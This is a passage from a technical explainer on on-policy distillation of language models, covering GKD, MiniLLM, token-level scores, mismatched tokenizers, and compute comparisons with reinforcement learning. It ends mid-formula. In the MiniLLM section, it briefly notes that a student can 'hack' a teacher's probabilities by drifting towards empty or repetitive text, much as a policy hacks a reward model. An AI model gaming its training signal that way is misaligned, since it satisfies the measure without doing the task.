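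The quadratic bound also allows for a learner that fails completely outside its training data. That is too pessimistic for a language model, which has seen a vast range of text in pretraining, including errors and corrections. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 paper by He and colleagues which argues that the mismatch may not be critical, and several others which link it to poor text. A measurement in *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) supports the concern, at least for small models. It estimated how much extra error a distilled GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters built up because it was continuing its own text. The extra error kept growing with answer length under conventional distillation, but under on-policy distillation it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens.

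Whether a mistake can be repaired depends on the task. A language model cannot delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. In a long piece of reasoning, *u* may therefore be small, but a false statement in a one-sentence answer usually goes uncorrected.

DAgger also needs an expert that can choose a good action in any situation the learner reaches. The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could find a good move from almost any position. A teacher model only predicts what is likely to follow the student's prefix, and after a strange prefix it may continue badly too. Song and Zheng (2026) warn in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the teacher's probabilities may be poorly calibrated on such prefixes, and that matching them could destabilise training. Imitation learning therefore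 gives a good reason to train on the student's text, but its guarantee does not carry over to language models.

### Generalised knowledge distillation

Agarwal and colleagues applied DAgger's idea to language models in a method called generalised knowledge distillation (GKD). Before each update, the algorithm chooses at random where the text will come from. With probability λ, the student writes answers to a batch of prompts. Otherwise the algorithm takes answers from a fixed dataset, written by people or by the teacher. The teacher then computes its probabilities at every prefix, and the update moves the student's probabilities towards them. The loss is

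$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[D(y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{student}}\big[D(y)\big]$$

where *D* is the divergence between teacher and student, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The algorithm treats the student's text as fixed. It changes what the student predicts at those prefixes, but gives no credit for steering towards prefixes where the two models agree. This keeps training stable and close to ordinary supervised learning.

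Since the teacher's whole distribution is available at each prefix, the choice of divergence is separate from the choice of author. Forward KL works on the student's text as well as on the teacher's. Agarwal and colleagues also tried the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the teacher's distribution *q* and the student's *p* with a mixture of the two:

$$D_{JSD(\beta)} = \beta\, D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m) + (1-\beta)\, D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \beta q + (1-\beta)p$$

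The gradients of the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence behave like those of forward KL when β is close to 0 and like those of reverse KL when β is close to 1. Unlike either KL, this divergence has an upper limit (0.69 for β = 0.5), so a token to which the teacher assigns almost no probability cannot dominate the loss.

The teacher was a T5 model from Google with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 to 800 million. On news summaries, training on their own text improved the students, on average, 2.1 times as much as conventional distillation did. The ratio of gains was 1.7 for translation and 1.9 for GSM8K's school mathematics. The models were weak by later standards, since the mathematics teacher solved only 27.9% of the test problems. On summaries, on-policy distillation with 5% of the articles and no human summaries beat conventional distillation with the full dataset.

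On GSM8K, training only on the student's text beat training on the fixed dataset or on a mixture of the two. The best divergence depended on the task. Jensen-Shannon variants did best on translation, forward KL did well on mathematics, and reverse KL was clearly better for following general instructions. Moving from forward to reverse KL made summaries less varied but often better when sampled at a high temperature, and the differences in quality shrank at low temperatures.

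*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that newer methods increasingly use reverse KL because it performs better in practice. It also reports that reverse KL can be low even when the student matches the teacher poorly on less likely tokens.

GKD can also be combined with RLAIF. Agarwal and colleagues trained a student to maximise (1 − α) times the reward minus α times its divergence from the teacher, whereas the usual penalised objective keeps the policy close to its own starting point. The reward came from a model that estimated whether a summary followed from the article. A student with 250 million parameters learned to write summaries more consistent with the article than those of its teacher, which was twelve times larger. A higher α brought the summaries closer to human ones but reduced the gain in consistency.

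### MiniLLM

Gu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research, minimise the reverse KL over whole answers. They use a policy gradient in which each token's credit is a sum over that token and all later ones:

$$R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \log \frac{q(y_{t'} \mid x, y_{<t'})}{p(y_{t'} \mid x, y_{<t'})}$$

A token can therefore lose credit for leading to bad text later, an effect that GKD ignores. But the sum is noisy, and it favours short answers because its terms are negative on average, so each additional token tends to lower the total. The student drifted towards empty answers. It also learned to repeat phrases, because the teacher gives repeated phrases a high probability.

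Gu and colleagues made three changes to prevent this. They averaged over the later tokens instead of adding them up, and computed the current token's part exactly over the whole vocabulary. They also sampled each token from a mixture of the teacher (weight 0.2) and the student (weight 0.8), and reweighted the update to correct for the teacher's share.

For the smallest GPT-2 student, the full method scored 24.6 on a measure of overlap with human answers. The score was 23.7 without the exact computation, 20.4 without the teacher's share of the sampling and 14.7 without the averaging. The reverse KL fell during training even in the runs that produced repetitive or meaningless text, so a student can hack a teacher's probabilities much as a policy hacks a reward model.

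In the main comparison, GPT-4 graded answers to 500 instructions. The table gives each model's total score as a percentage of the total for human answers.

| Student | Fine-tuning on human answers | Word-level distillation | Sequence-level distillation | MiniLLM | Teacher (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 52.6 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 67.9 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
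| LLaMA-7B | 73.0 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 |

The gain was eight points for the smallest of these students and one to three for the others. MiniLLM changes both the author of the text and the direction of the KL divergence, so the table cannot show which change helped. The GKD experiments are better evidence because they varied the two separately.

### The case for the teacher's text

Training on a teacher's answers is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The teacher writes the answers once, and any number of students can learn from them. This training needs only text, so the teacher can be a proprietary model whose token probabilities are hidden. GKD and MiniLLM need those probabilities, and the teacher has to keep running throughout training. Song and Zheng describe other on-policy methods that use rewards or preferences between answers instead of the probabilities.

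Training on a teacher's written answers can make a much smaller model good at competition mathematics. DeepSeek trained students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Thinking Machines reports that students built on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on 800,000 prompts. An 8-billion-parameter student of an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% on the same test.

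These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that errors normally grow as fast as the quadratic bound allows. Even with one mistake in 10,000 tokens, the bound allows 2,500 ruined tokens in an answer of 5,000. One possible explanation is that reasoning models often check and correct their own work, so the teacher's text contains examples of recovering from mistakes. The scores include no comparison with on-policy training, so they do not show that it would have done worse. Thinking Machines also points to earlier research in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. That is unlikely to explain the AIME scores, because the test has fixed correct answers, but it could still apply to questions that are harder to check.

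The teacher's text can also show the student things it would never write. Suppose a student gives a useful first step a probability of one in a million. In 64,000 rollouts it will probably never take that step, so it gets no practice with anything that follows. A single teacher answer that begins with the step adds 13.8 to the supervised loss, and training on it raises the step's probability immediately. A teacher that supplies its full distribution could also raise that probability during on-policy training, but the student would still have to reach the later prefixes on its own. Thinking Machines therefore recommends fine-tuning on new material before on-policy distillation. Agarwal and colleagues and Gu and colleagues also started from fine-tuned students, so their results measure what on-policy training adds to supervised fine-tuning and don't show how well it works alone.

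## How a teacher's token probabilities become a training signal

On-policy distillation converts the teacher's probabilities into a score for each token the student generated, then uses that score as the advantage in an ordinary policy-gradient update. At each position, the standard version uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student generated.

### The training loop

Thinking Machines runs the method on existing reinforcement learning code. Each round of training has four steps:

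1. The student writes rollouts for a batch of prompts, and the program records the log of the student's probability for each token.
2. The teacher reads each rollout and returns the log of its own probability for each of the same tokens.
3. The program subtracts the student's figure from the teacher's to get the token score.
4. A policy-gradient update uses each token's score as its advantage.

With *q* for the teacher and *p* for the student, the score is

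$$A_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token's score is positive when the teacher was more likely than the student to write that token at that point, and negative when it was less likely. Scoring is quick because the teacher writes nothing. A model needs one pass through its network for every token it writes, but it can compute its probabilities for all the tokens of an existing text in a single pass. The rollout doesn't have to be complete, because a token's score doesn't depend on later tokens. Code with a KL penalty already computes the same quantity with the reference model, so Thinking Machines notes that replacing the reference model with the teacher can be a one-line change.

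Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some prefix.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Token score | −1.79 | +0.81 |

The student writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so the average score is 0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.4 × 0.81 = −0.75. This is the negative of the reverse KL divergence at that prefix, so raising the average score lowers the divergence. The score of a single sampled token is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average.

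If the student writes A, the negative score lowers A's probability. With a step size of 0.1 applied directly to the logits (the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities), A's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.57. If the student writes B, the positive score raises B's probability, and A's falls to 0.58. Either way, the student moves towards the teacher. Once the two distributions match, both scores are zero and the updates stop. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a larger vocabulary, a single update can also move the probabilities of some unwritten tokens away from the teacher's. Only the average update over many samples is sure to point towards the teacher.

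### The same objective as penalised reinforcement learning

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation is a special case of RLHF's penalised objective. Take the negative reverse KL over whole answers, then add and subtract the log-probability of the answer under some reference model:

$$-D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\Big] - D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

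The first term is an average reward, with $r = \log(q/\pi_{ref})$. The second is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, with β equal to 1. The solution to the penalised objective is the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Since β is 1, this factor equals $q/\pi_{ref}$. The reference model therefore cancels, and the optimum is the teacher, *q*, for any choice of reference model.

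This reward has the same form as the one that DPO derives from a policy. If the teacher is the optimal policy from penalised reinforcement learning on the reference model, $\log(q/\pi_{ref})$ equals the original reward divided by β, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Distilling this teacher into the reference model amounts to repeating the reinforcement learning, except that the reward comes at each token instead of once at the end.

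### Going past the teacher

In ordinary distillation the reward and the penalty always have equal weight. Yang and colleagues, at Renmin University and Tencent, multiply the reward by a factor λ and call the result Generalized On-Policy Distillation:

$$\max_p\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\Big] - D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

The optimum is now proportional to $q^{\lambda}\,\pi_{ref}^{\,1-\lambda}$. In the two-token case, with the initial student as the reference model, λ = 0.5 gives a student with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.71, between its starting point and the teacher. With λ = 1.25 they are 0.05 and 0.95, beyond the teacher's 0.1 and 0.9. Each token's advantage becomes

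$$A_t + (\lambda - 1)\log\frac{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Even when the student matches the teacher, the added term keeps pushing the student in the direction in which the teacher differs from the reference model.

To test this, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, once on mathematics and once on code. They used the two resulting models as teachers for the original. They also distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into two smaller ones. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions or three coding tests.

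| Task and models | Student before | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B teacher and student | 15.4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| Code, 4B teacher and student | 52.4 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics, 30B teacher, 4B student | 15.4 | 42.6 | 45.3 | 59.7 |
| Mathematics, 30B teacher, 1.7B student | 8.8 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 59.7 |

Values of λ below 1 produced students that fell between the original model and the teacher in both accuracy and answer length. At λ = 1.25, students with same-sized teachers slightly outperformed them. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score to only 46.9, so stopping its training too early does not fully explain the student's lead. A single student trained with both same-sized teachers also outperformed each in its own field, scoring 47.7 on mathematics and 62.0 on code.

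The gains over ordinary distillation are between 1.3 and 2.7 points. Those in the first two rows of the table may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose λ = 1.25 after seeing results on the same tests. They kept that value for the larger teacher without further tuning. The students with λ above 1 also wrote longer answers, and the extra reasoning may account for part of the improvement. Preference training on weak pairs may work for a similar reason.

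Raising λ to 1.5 could make training unstable and reduce accuracy, probably because the log ratio between teacher and reference model contains errors as well as skill, and a large λ magnifies both. Some of the errors arise because a large teacher and a small reference model differ in much more than what the teacher learned in post-training. Yang and colleagues therefore tried using the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as the reference. This improved the results further, but it requires a second large model that developers may not be able to obtain. The researchers had no such checkpoint for their 30-billion-parameter teacher, so they ran the test with their own 4-billion-parameter teachers.

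### What is lost when each token gets only its own score

The exact gradient of the divergence between whole answers credits each token with its own score plus the scores of all later tokens. MiniLLM uses a modified form of this gradient. The standard method credits each token with only its own score. Like GKD, it treats the student's prefixes as fixed, so it does not follow the exact gradient, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

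Suppose an answer can start in two ways, and both models give each opening a probability of 0.5. The student matches the teacher perfectly after the first opening but does badly after the second, where its later scores add up to −2 on average. Each opening has a score of log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the standard method doesn't change how often the student chooses each one and only tries to improve what follows the second. With full credit, the later scores count toward the opening, so the second gets −2 and the student learns to avoid it. That would be better for a student too small ever to match the teacher there. A student that can match the teacher everywhere loses nothing in principle by using the standard method, since once it matches, all its scores are zero under either method.

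The standard method has this bias, but its updates are steadier. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the worst-case variance of the two updates for an answer of *T* tokens. It grows with $T^4$ under full credit and with $T^2$ when each token gets only its own score, so doubling the length multiplies the first bound by 16 and the second by 4. These upper limits are a poor guide to typical noise, but in the paper's small artificial task, variance also generally rose as later scores were given more weight. At full weight, the policy drifted and did not move consistently to its target. Thinking Machines also tried giving later scores some weight on real models and found no improvement.

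### One token, sixteen tokens or the whole vocabulary

At every prefix, the teacher computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, but the sampled-token method uses only the sampled token's probability. A full-vocabulary version uses all the probabilities to compute the exact reverse KL at each prefix. A top-*k* version computes the reverse KL over either the student's or the teacher's *k* most likely tokens, usually after rescaling both models' probabilities to sum to one over those tokens.

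For a 7,000-token answer and a vocabulary of 150,000, the sampled-token version needs 7,000 numbers from the teacher, a top-16 version needs 112,000, and the full version needs about a billion. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the top 16 in its experiments to reduce this number, although doing so ignores the rest of the distribution.

A loss computed only on the teacher's most likely tokens can miss large differences on the other tokens. Suppose the teacher gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the student gives them 0.2 and 0.1. After rescaling, both models have two thirds and one third, so a top-2 loss is zero. But the student puts 70% of its probability on the remaining tokens, while the teacher puts 10% there. If there is only one remaining token, the full reverse KL is 1.03.

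Two groups have reached opposite conclusions about whether a single token is enough. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with the sampled token and with the student's top 1, 4, 16 and 64. The sampled token did about as well as any list, and lists longer than four brought almost no further gain. Only the top-1 version was clearly worse. It always scores the student's most likely token, and a small change in the student can switch which token that is, so its signal jumps about. Sampling picks different tokens in proportion to their probability and covers all the likely ones over time. (Rescaling a list of one would give both models a probability of 1 and no signal at all, so the top-1 runs presumably skipped that step.)

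Fu and colleagues call the sampled-token version brittle. They distilled OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared that version with one that uses a list of the teacher's top tokens. In some runs, they also excluded special tokens, such as end-of-text markers, from the loss.

| Model | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2 |
| Sampled token | 36.4 |
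| Sampled token, special tokens masked | 40.7 |
| Teacher's top tokens | 41.7 |
| Teacher's top tokens, special tokens masked | 41.5 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

The choice of teacher probably explains much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' teacher was the student after further reinforcement learning. The two models' probabilities were already close, and the tokens in both models' top 16 carried 97% to 99% of the total probability. OpenThinker3-7B also started from the same model as its student, but supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data had made it differ much more from the student. Answers could also be longer in the runs with that teacher, which had a context of 16,000 tokens, while Li and colleagues' usual limit was about 7,000.

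When the student and teacher assign very different probabilities, a few extreme scores can dominate an update. If the student writes a token with probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.00001, the score is −10.8, which outweighs a hundred tokens with scores of 0.1. Special tokens are a common cause of extreme scores, because two models may mark the end of an answer differently. In one batch that Zhang and colleagues examined, an end-of-text token with a score of −22.5 accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 token positions had on each other's updates.

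Masking such tokens closed most of the gap in Fu and colleagues' table without changing the number of tokens scored. That comparison is noisy, since most of the gain from masking comes from AIME 2024, where the student solved five more of the 30 problems. In a more careful test, which averaged 32 answers to each AIME problem, the student scored 20.4% when trained on the sampled token and 17.7% when trained on the teacher's top tokens. The order reversed when the researchers used top-*p* sampling, which stops the student from writing very unlikely tokens. The sampled token then gave 21.6% and the teacher's top tokens 23.6%. The 19.8% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative, from 34.8 to 41.7, and comes from runs that alternated mathematics with tasks in a simulated household.

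For a teacher close to the student, using the teacher's probability for only the sampled token appears to be good enough and takes the least compute. With a more distant teacher, masking mismatched markers and keeping very unlikely tokens out of rollouts are worth trying before using probabilities for a longer list of tokens.

Using the whole vocabulary does not help with tokens the student almost never writes. Zhang and colleagues show that the full version is the average of the sampled-token updates, so the student's probability still scales the push on each token. In the two-token case, the average push on B's logit is 0.62. If the student gave B a probability of 0.001, the push would be only 0.009, even though the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities would be much larger. Forward KL, which weights tokens by the teacher's probability, would give pushes of 0.50 and 0.90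 in these two cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore switch to forward KL at prefixes where the student gives too little probability to the tokens the teacher is likely to write.

### How much of the score matters

The exact size of the score may not matter much. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, replaced the score with +1 when the teacher's probability was higher than the student's and −1 when it was lower. Across seven pairs of models, five trained on mathematics and two on code, the average results stayed within about one point of ordinary on-policy distillation. In one pair, they gave +1 only to tokens that the teacher was at least 2.2 times as likely as the student to write, and nothing to the rest. This used fewer than 1.5% of the tokens, and the student scored 64.5, compared with 64.1 for the ordinary method.

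They attribute this to the student repeatedly returning to similar prefixes. In the two-token case, a signal of −1 for A and +1 for B pushes the student towards B until its probability passes 0.9. The signs then switch and push it back. Larger scores get the student to 0.9 in fewer steps, but repeated small corrections also get it there. The teachers in these experiments were close relatives of their students, often the same model after more reinforcement learning, so the finding may not hold for pairs like Fu and colleagues'.

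### What a token score measures

Thinking Machines compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where a player learns only whether the game was won. It compares distillation on the teacher's text to watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. It compares on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of the player's own moves from "blunder" to "brilliant".

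Scoring a token is only loosely like grading a chess move. A chess program grades a move by looking ahead to see how it changes the chances of winning. A token score compares how likely the teacher and the student are to write the token, without looking ahead or checking whether the answer is correct. It therefore depends on the student as much as on the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives the answer "56" to "What is 7 times 8?" a probability of 0.7 and splits the rest among openings such as "The". If the student writes "56" with probability 0.99, its correct answer gets a score of −0.35. A wrong answer gets a positive score if the teacher was even more likely than the student to write it.

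An example from Thinking Machines shows both the strength and the limits of the signal. A trick question asks how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The right answer is zero, but a small Qwen3 model treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model that solves the problem correctly, gives low probabilities to the tokens that begin the misleading phrases, so those tokens get strongly negative scores. The wrong final answer gets hardly any penalty because it follows predictably from the arithmetic before it.

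Chess is partly similar, since a forced move in a lost position is not a blunder. But in the ice-cube answer, the student could still have written that ice melts and changed its answer. A chess program would count the failure to play a saving move as a mistake. The student's failure to correct itself counts as a mistake under the teacher's probabilities only if the teacher would probably have stopped and corrected the text at that point.

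Token scores carry some information about correctness. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over each rollout and compared right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. A randomly chosen right solution had a higher average than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time with one teacher and 75% with another, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the student improved only with the first teacher, so a signal that separates right from wrong answers is not enough for learning. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", but only in the sense that a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability.

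### Teachers with a different tokenizer

The token score requires the teacher's probability for the exact token that the student wrote, but models from different families often split text into different tokens. In an example from Fu and colleagues, the student writes the tag "<think>" as "<", "think" and ">", while the teacher would write it as "<th", "ink" and ">". The teacher therefore gives "<" a very low probability, and the student is penalized for text that both models would write.

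Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, compare stretches of text instead. Their program divides the student's answer into the teacher's tokens and moves along both versions until they end at the same character. That makes one chunk, and the search starts again from there. Within a chunk the program adds up each model's log-probabilities, giving $L_T$ for the teacher and $L_S$ for the student. It then divides the difference among the student's tokens:

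$$A_i = \Big(\frac{L_T}{L_S} - 1\Big)\log p_i$$

Suppose the student writes a word as two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the teacher writes it as one token with a probability of 0.4. The student's probability for the whole word is 0.1, so the chunk's score is log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. The formula assigns 0.42 to the first token and 0.97 to the second, which has the lower student probability. If the student and teacher each write a chunk as one token, the formula gives the ordinary token score. The division within a chunk is a convention, since the teacher's probabilities don't determine how much of the score each of the student's tokens should get.

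The researchers distilled Qwen3-8B into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The student's average on six tests of mathematics, science and code rose from 35.1 to 40.7, while the best earlier method for mismatched tokenizers reached 35.9. On one of the six tests, GPQA-Diamond, the fine-tuned student got only 1.5% of multiple-choice questions right, far below chance. That suggests a problem with the format of its answers, but the average gain on the other five tests is still 5.5 points. The earlier methods did not train on the student's own rollouts, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the alignment from that of on-policy training. A second experiment, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of its own 7-billion-parameter distilled model, gave a smaller rise, from 48.8 to 52.0.

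### Teachers that return only text

A teacher that returns only text can't provide token scores. Song and Zheng list rewards, preferences between answers, and adversarial feedback as signals that such a teacher can still support. They name GAD, a 2025 method, as a leading example for this kind of teacher.

Adversarial feedback usually relies on a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student then gets a higher reward the more its answer looks like the teacher's to the discriminator. In theory this recovers part of what the hidden probabilities would have supplied. Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of answers from both models and returns the probability *D* that an answer came from the teacher. If it is perfect, then

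$$\log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

If the teacher is three times as likely as the student to write an answer, *D* = 0.75 and the formula gives 1.10, which is the sum of the answer's token scores. The student receives only this total, not the score for each token, so the signal is again one number per answer, as in RLAIF.

A real discriminator works like a reward model trained on pairs in which the teacher's answer is always labeled better, so it too can reward superficial features such as length and become less accurate as the student changes.

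## What on-policy distillation costs and achieves compared with reinforcement learning

Developers adopted on-policy distillation largely because training with a score for every token seemed to take much less compute than training with one reward per answer. The best-known evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen team.

### The Qwen3 comparison

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models of different sizes. The largest went through four stages of post-training, two of them reinforcement learning. The developers used distillation instead for six smaller models. They fine-tuned each one on answers from larger Qwen3 models, then distilled on-policy from a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. To compare costs, they took an 8-billion-parameter model after the fine-tuning and continued its training in two ways.

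| Training of the 8B model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teachers' answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation instead | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation raised the student's AIME 2024 score by 19.4 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 12.6 points and used ten times as many GPU hours. Distillation also raised the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers was right. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning had not improved this kind of measure. The distilled student therefore seems to have learned approaches it had almost never used before. It still scored below both of the models that could have been its teacher, which reached 81.4% and 85.7%.

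### Thinking Machines' replication

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in October 2025. Its student, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with answers from another Alibaba reasoning model. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each.

The company estimates that on-policy distillation takes 9 to 30 times less compute than further supervised fine-tuning; it does not give this figure for reinforcement learning. Nobody ran the extra fine-tuning, so its compute is extrapolated. The student's score had been rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and on that trend it would reach 70% at about two million prompts. The table shows the estimated compute for raising the score from 60% to 70%, in units of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

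| Method | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning (extrapolated) | 150 | 340 |
| On-policy distillation | 8.2 | 8.4 |

If a dataset of teacher answers already exists, fine-tuning uses only the student's compute of 150, which is 9 times the 16.6 for distillation. If the teacher first has to write the answers, fine-tuning uses 490, or 30 times as much as distillation. Thinking Machines also gives a ratio of 18 in GPU hours, because GPUs can score existing text very efficiently. This is the ratio if the teacher's scoring takes no compute.

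These figures are conservative because Thinking Machines counted the compute of Qwen3-32B as the teacher, although it actually used the smaller Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. The extrapolation to two million prompts is less certain, since the trend might have flattened or steepened before that point. Thinking Machines estimates that Qwen's reinforcement learning run took about as much compute as the extrapolated fine-tuning, but this estimate depends on assumptions about the fine-tuning set-up.

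### Copying a policy learned by reinforcement learning

In a second experiment, which compares the two methods directly, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model as a teacher for the original one. The student reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps. The company reports that distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps, and 50 to 100 times less compute because it also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches. Shorter rollouts work because a teacher can score an unfinished answer, whereas reinforcement learning gives it no reward and so has to allow nearly full-length answers.

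These conditions favoured distillation because the teacher had started as the same model as the student, so the student already gave some probability to the teacher's outputs. When the two models differ more, distillation needs larger batches. The run from 60% to 70% used about 2,000 rollouts per step.

The company then repeated the distillation with a single prompt, a request for the limit of $\sqrt{x}\,(\sqrt[3]{x+1}-\sqrt[3]{x-1})$ as *x* grows. The student wrote 256 answers in each of 20 steps, or 5,120 in all, and roughly matched the teacher on AIME 2024. The limit is 0, and memorising that would not help with other problems. Under GRPO, the student would stop learning once every answer was right. Token scores can still improve it then, because they depend on its reasoning as well as its answer.

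*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) provides further evidence that the student learns more than answers from the teacher. Teachers trained with reinforcement learning improved their students even when the training set contained only problems the teachers failed to solve.

### How much information a score carries

Thinking Machines explains the difference in speed by how much information each method gets from an answer. Learning whether an answer is right provides at most one bit. It provides less when the result is more predictable, such as 0.47 bits if the policy succeeds one time in ten and 0.08 bits if it succeeds one time in a hundred. A grade from 1 to 10 provides up to 3.3 bits. These amounts don't grow with the length of the answer, although longer answers take more computation to generate. On-policy distillation scores every token, so the information it provides grows in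 proportion to the answer's length.

This is an upper limit, and most of it seems to go unused. An answer of 7,000 tokens gets 7,000 scores, but distillation cut the number of training steps by a factor of only 7 to 10 compared with reinforcement learning. One reason is that teacher and student nearly agree on most tokens. Lin and colleagues, who matched ordinary distillation using under 1.5% of the tokens, found little disagreement on more than 90% of them. Pushing the student away from the teacher on those tokens did no serious harm, but pushing it away on the few tokens with strong disagreement made training fail. Still, 1.5% of 7,000 is about 100 tokens, so distillation keeps a considerable advantage over a single reward.

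Checking a final answer can also provide information that neither model had, whereas token scores contain only what the teacher has already learned.

### Who pays for the teacher

All these comparisons start with a finished teacher. In the 70-step experiment, a developer who wanted only that one model would have had it before distillation began. Qwen's figure of 1,800 GPU hours excludes the teacher's post-training. For the 235-billion-parameter model, that included 170 steps of reinforcement learning on 3,995 checkable problems, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%.

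Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as a search in which the policy tries variations on what it already does until one earns more reward. Most of the compute goes into these attempts. Distillation copies the final strategy without repeating the search, but some model has to discover that strategy first.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a variant of on-policy distillation raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates. GRPO brought the same student to about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. But the 8-billion-parameter teacher had itself been trained with 105 updates of GRPO, which brings the total for distillation to 255, and each of the teacher's updates took more compute because of its size. For a single student, distillation therefore probably saved no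 compute overall, though it did produce a better model, perhaps because a larger model can find good strategies that a small one almost never samples.

The balance changes with several students. Let *T* be the cost of making the teacher, *R* the cost of training one student by reinforcement learning, and *D* the cost of distilling into it. For *n* students, distillation is cheaper overall when

$$T + nD < nR, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > \frac{T}{R-D}$$

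With Qwen's figures, *R* − *D* is 16,120 GPU hours. If training the teacher had taken 100,000 GPU hours (an invented figure), distillation would save GPU hours overall from the seventh student on. The formula assumes that each method takes the same number of GPU hours for every student and that both methods produce equally good students. A developer who wants the large model anyway, or can download a suitable one, can set *T* to zero and saves GPU hours from the first student.

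*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) distinguishes external teachers, which come from outside the student's training pipeline, from teachers that the developer trains with reinforcement learning from the student's own starting point. Distillation from an external teacher usually costs the developer less overall than reinforcement learning. Developers who make their own teachers still have to run all the reinforcement learning, and then the distillation as well. Many now do this anyway because it lets them combine several teachers in one student.

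### Merging specialists

Developers want one model that can do mathematics, write software and hold a conversation. Reinforcement learning on all of these skills at once can improve one while weakening another, and training them one after another can weaken those learned earlier. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the developer trains a separate specialist model for each skill and then distils all of the specialists into one student.

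The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi did this with a model of 309 billion parameters. The developers first fine-tuned a general model. Starting from there, they trained specialists by reinforcement learning in fields such as mathematics, coding and web search. The fine-tuned model then became the student. It answers prompts from every field, and a routing rule sends each answer to the teacher for that field. By default, Xiaomi adds an ordinary reward for the outcome, so that each token's advantage is

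$$A_t = \log \frac{q_{d(x)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha A_{\text{reward}}$$

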